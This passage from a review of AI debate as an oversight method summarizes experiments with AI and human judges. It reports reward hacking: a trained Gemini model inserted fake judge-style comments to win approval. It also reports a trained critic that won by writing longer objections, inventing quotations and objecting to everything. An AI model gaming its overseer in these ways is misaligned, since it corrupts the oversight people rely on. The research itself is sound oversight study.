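Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so nobody can say which mattered more. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

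A more basic limitation is that the critic was free to agree with the proposer, which makes it more like an independent reviewer than a losing bidder. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, which suggests they mostly adopted its verdict. Adopting the verdict works well when the critic is honest, but these results are little evidence of how judges would do with a critic that gains by misleading them.

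### Why the same group's earlier experiment failed

Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. In their experiments, the weaker GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without arguments worked at least as well as either method in nearly every condition.

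In half of those conditions, two debaters each proposed a solution, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. The worst results came when both solutions were wrong. In those cases, on programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge reached the right verdict 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

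The later experiment avoided this problem by having a single solution and a critic that could call it wrong. But the problem can't explain all 11 losses, because at least three came from debates over a single solution. The later study also used stronger models, harder tasks and a different score. None of its successful judges had been used in the earlier study. Qwen3-4B judged in both, and debate never beat consultancy with it. Elasky and Nakasako blamed the judges' limited ability, and the later results mostly support that explanation.

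In these experiments, debate beat consultancy only when each debater wrote four speeches and kept the best. On the puzzles, this raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy in single-solution debates from 72.6 to 80.1 percent, while its accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0 to 75.0 percent. The result gave some reason to hope that training the debaters would help.

### What happens when a developer trains the debaters

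Debate was meant as a training method, but most experiments only ask existing models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them only to monitor it.

In the version without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 30 percent of the way through training it did this in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

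With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its gains. The best accuracy during training was only a little higher, however:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

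The critic also learned to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections, and because the judge favored length, it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference in the end, because it was still rewarded for defeating the solution. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

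The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation by generating many solutions to each question and keeping those the judge liked best. On programming questions, a judge working alone selected worse solutions, and adding a critic fixed the problem. Also selecting the critic's most effective objections produced no measurable further improvement. The main results cover only 28 questions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

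Rebuttals helped on Arcadia's programming questions and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. In the Gemini experiment, they helped only after the researchers had weakened the judge. These results don't really contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters weren't trained to win, because a proposer needs a reply more when its critic has learned to invent faults.

### People as judges

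An AI judge is only a stand-in for the people who would oversee AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half began with a false belief about the subject.

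Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left another group at about 50 percent. The improvement is statistically significant, but random guessing would score 50 percent, and the debate group started well below that, so its members could have gained several points just by guessing again. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterward did not raise accuracy further.

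The same study tried AI judges without giving them any beliefs beforehand:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |

Only the changes for Gemma and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant. Gemma, a very small model, would have done much better to ignore the debate.

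A false belief could also survive a debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one, it chose correctly 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterward. Irving and colleagues had worried about judges whose minds no argument would change, and here the argument seems to have made the judge slightly less accurate. GPT-5.2 also did worse after the debate when instructed to hold false beliefs, while the other three commercial models improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 4 to 20 percent.

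### How good the judge has to be

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate would help only judges above some minimum level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for experiments to test whether people are above that level.

There is fairly good evidence that AI judges need some minimum level of ability for debate to help them. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, gained nothing from debates about hidden texts and did worse with debate than alone on the other written tasks. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), seven models of different strengths each judged a tournament between debaters. Six produced the same ranking, and the weakest could not tell the debaters apart. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B also fit this pattern.

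However, the judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of its programming problems and gained almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a judge needs to be good at checking objections more than at finding answers.

A judge can also be too capable to benefit from debate. When Kenton and colleagues used the same model as judge and debater on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the judge did worse after a debate than when it answered alone. Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge can follow an objection that it would not have found for itself.

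How much checking skill the judge needs depends on the critic's motives. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are wrong. An honest critic objects to 24 of those and, by mistake, to 7 of the 70 correct ones. A critic that cares only about winning objects to all 100. The judge approves any solution that draws no objection, and makes this many mistakes:

| How the judge treats objections | Honest critic | Critic that always objects |
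|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 30 | 30 |
| Believes them all | 13 | 70 |
| Guesses whether each is valid | About 22 | 50 |
| Judges 90% of them correctly | About 9 | 10 |

A judge can get most of the benefit of an honest critic by trusting it. If the critic always objects, a judge who trusts it does very badly, and only a judge who can check the objections does well. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were much like the honest critic, but training in the Gemini experiment pushed the critic toward always objecting.

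That experiment also tested how far a good critic can make up for a poor judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge reached without a rebuttal. An extra round of argument can therefore partly compensate for a weaker judge.

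But in another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to recognize wrong solutions. Apparently, it could have known the truth and still failed to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A buyer who has an excellent adviser but doesn't know how to weigh the advice has a similar problem.

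Weak judges fall furthest behind on the hardest questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges answered expert-level science and general knowledge questions on which two strong models disagreed. After a debate, they were right 49.2 percent of the time. When the models instead looked for the exact point of disagreement and could change their answers, the judges were right 62.1 percent of the time. This method reduces the judge's work by relying more on the models to be honest.

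### Does the minimum rise as debaters improve?

Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made the same judge more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. If this pattern held, a judge of fixed ability could oversee increasingly skilled debaters. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study found a much smaller effect, mostly on questions about texts the judge could not see.

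However, Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others of four oversight games, including debate. It found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. In the Gemini experiment, the critic learned to overwhelm a judge that never changed. A stronger debater has better arguments for the truth but is also better at finding the judge's weaknesses, and training to win rewards both skills. The minimum probably rises during training unless the developer also improves the judge or restricts the debaters.

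### What tools can and cannot do for the judge

With the tool that marked real quotations, the judge could be sure whether a debater had invented a passage, but it still had to decide what the passage meant. The tool could make up for a judge's lack of access to the story, but not for poor reading comprehension. Gemma 7B had such a tool too, and debates about hidden texts still did not help it.

Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator only to the debaters, to make them stronger than the judge. A calculator might help a judge of arithmetic more than debate does, but their result doesn't show how well a judge would do with one.

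A judge of computer programs would hardly need a debate if it had a complete set of tests, but real tests have gaps. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 tasks in their original programming benchmark had broken tests, and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Disagreements between debaters often pointed to such ambiguities. Repairing the benchmark improved the judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 percentage points. The debaters showed their overseers faults in the requirements, which bidders for a weapons contract seldom do. Unlike bidders, the debaters had no sale to lose, but people still had to recognize the problem and rewrite the tasks.

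### The trouble with questions that have answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with answers that researchers could look up or test, which may make debate look more effective than it is. A critic can show that a program is wrong with one failing input, and the judge can work through that input step by step. There may be no equivalent for a claim that a research plan is unwise or that a safety argument has overlooked something. Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have much more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on questions like these.

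These results may also make debate look more effective than it is. Developers had already trained most of the debaters to be honest, so those assigned a wrong answer may have defended it less well than a determined liar would.

In one respect, though, the mathematics experiment was a harder test of debate than real use might be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. A judge that accepted the critic's objection therefore still had to work out the answer itself. If it had been asked whether the reasoning was sound, finding one faulty step would have been enough.
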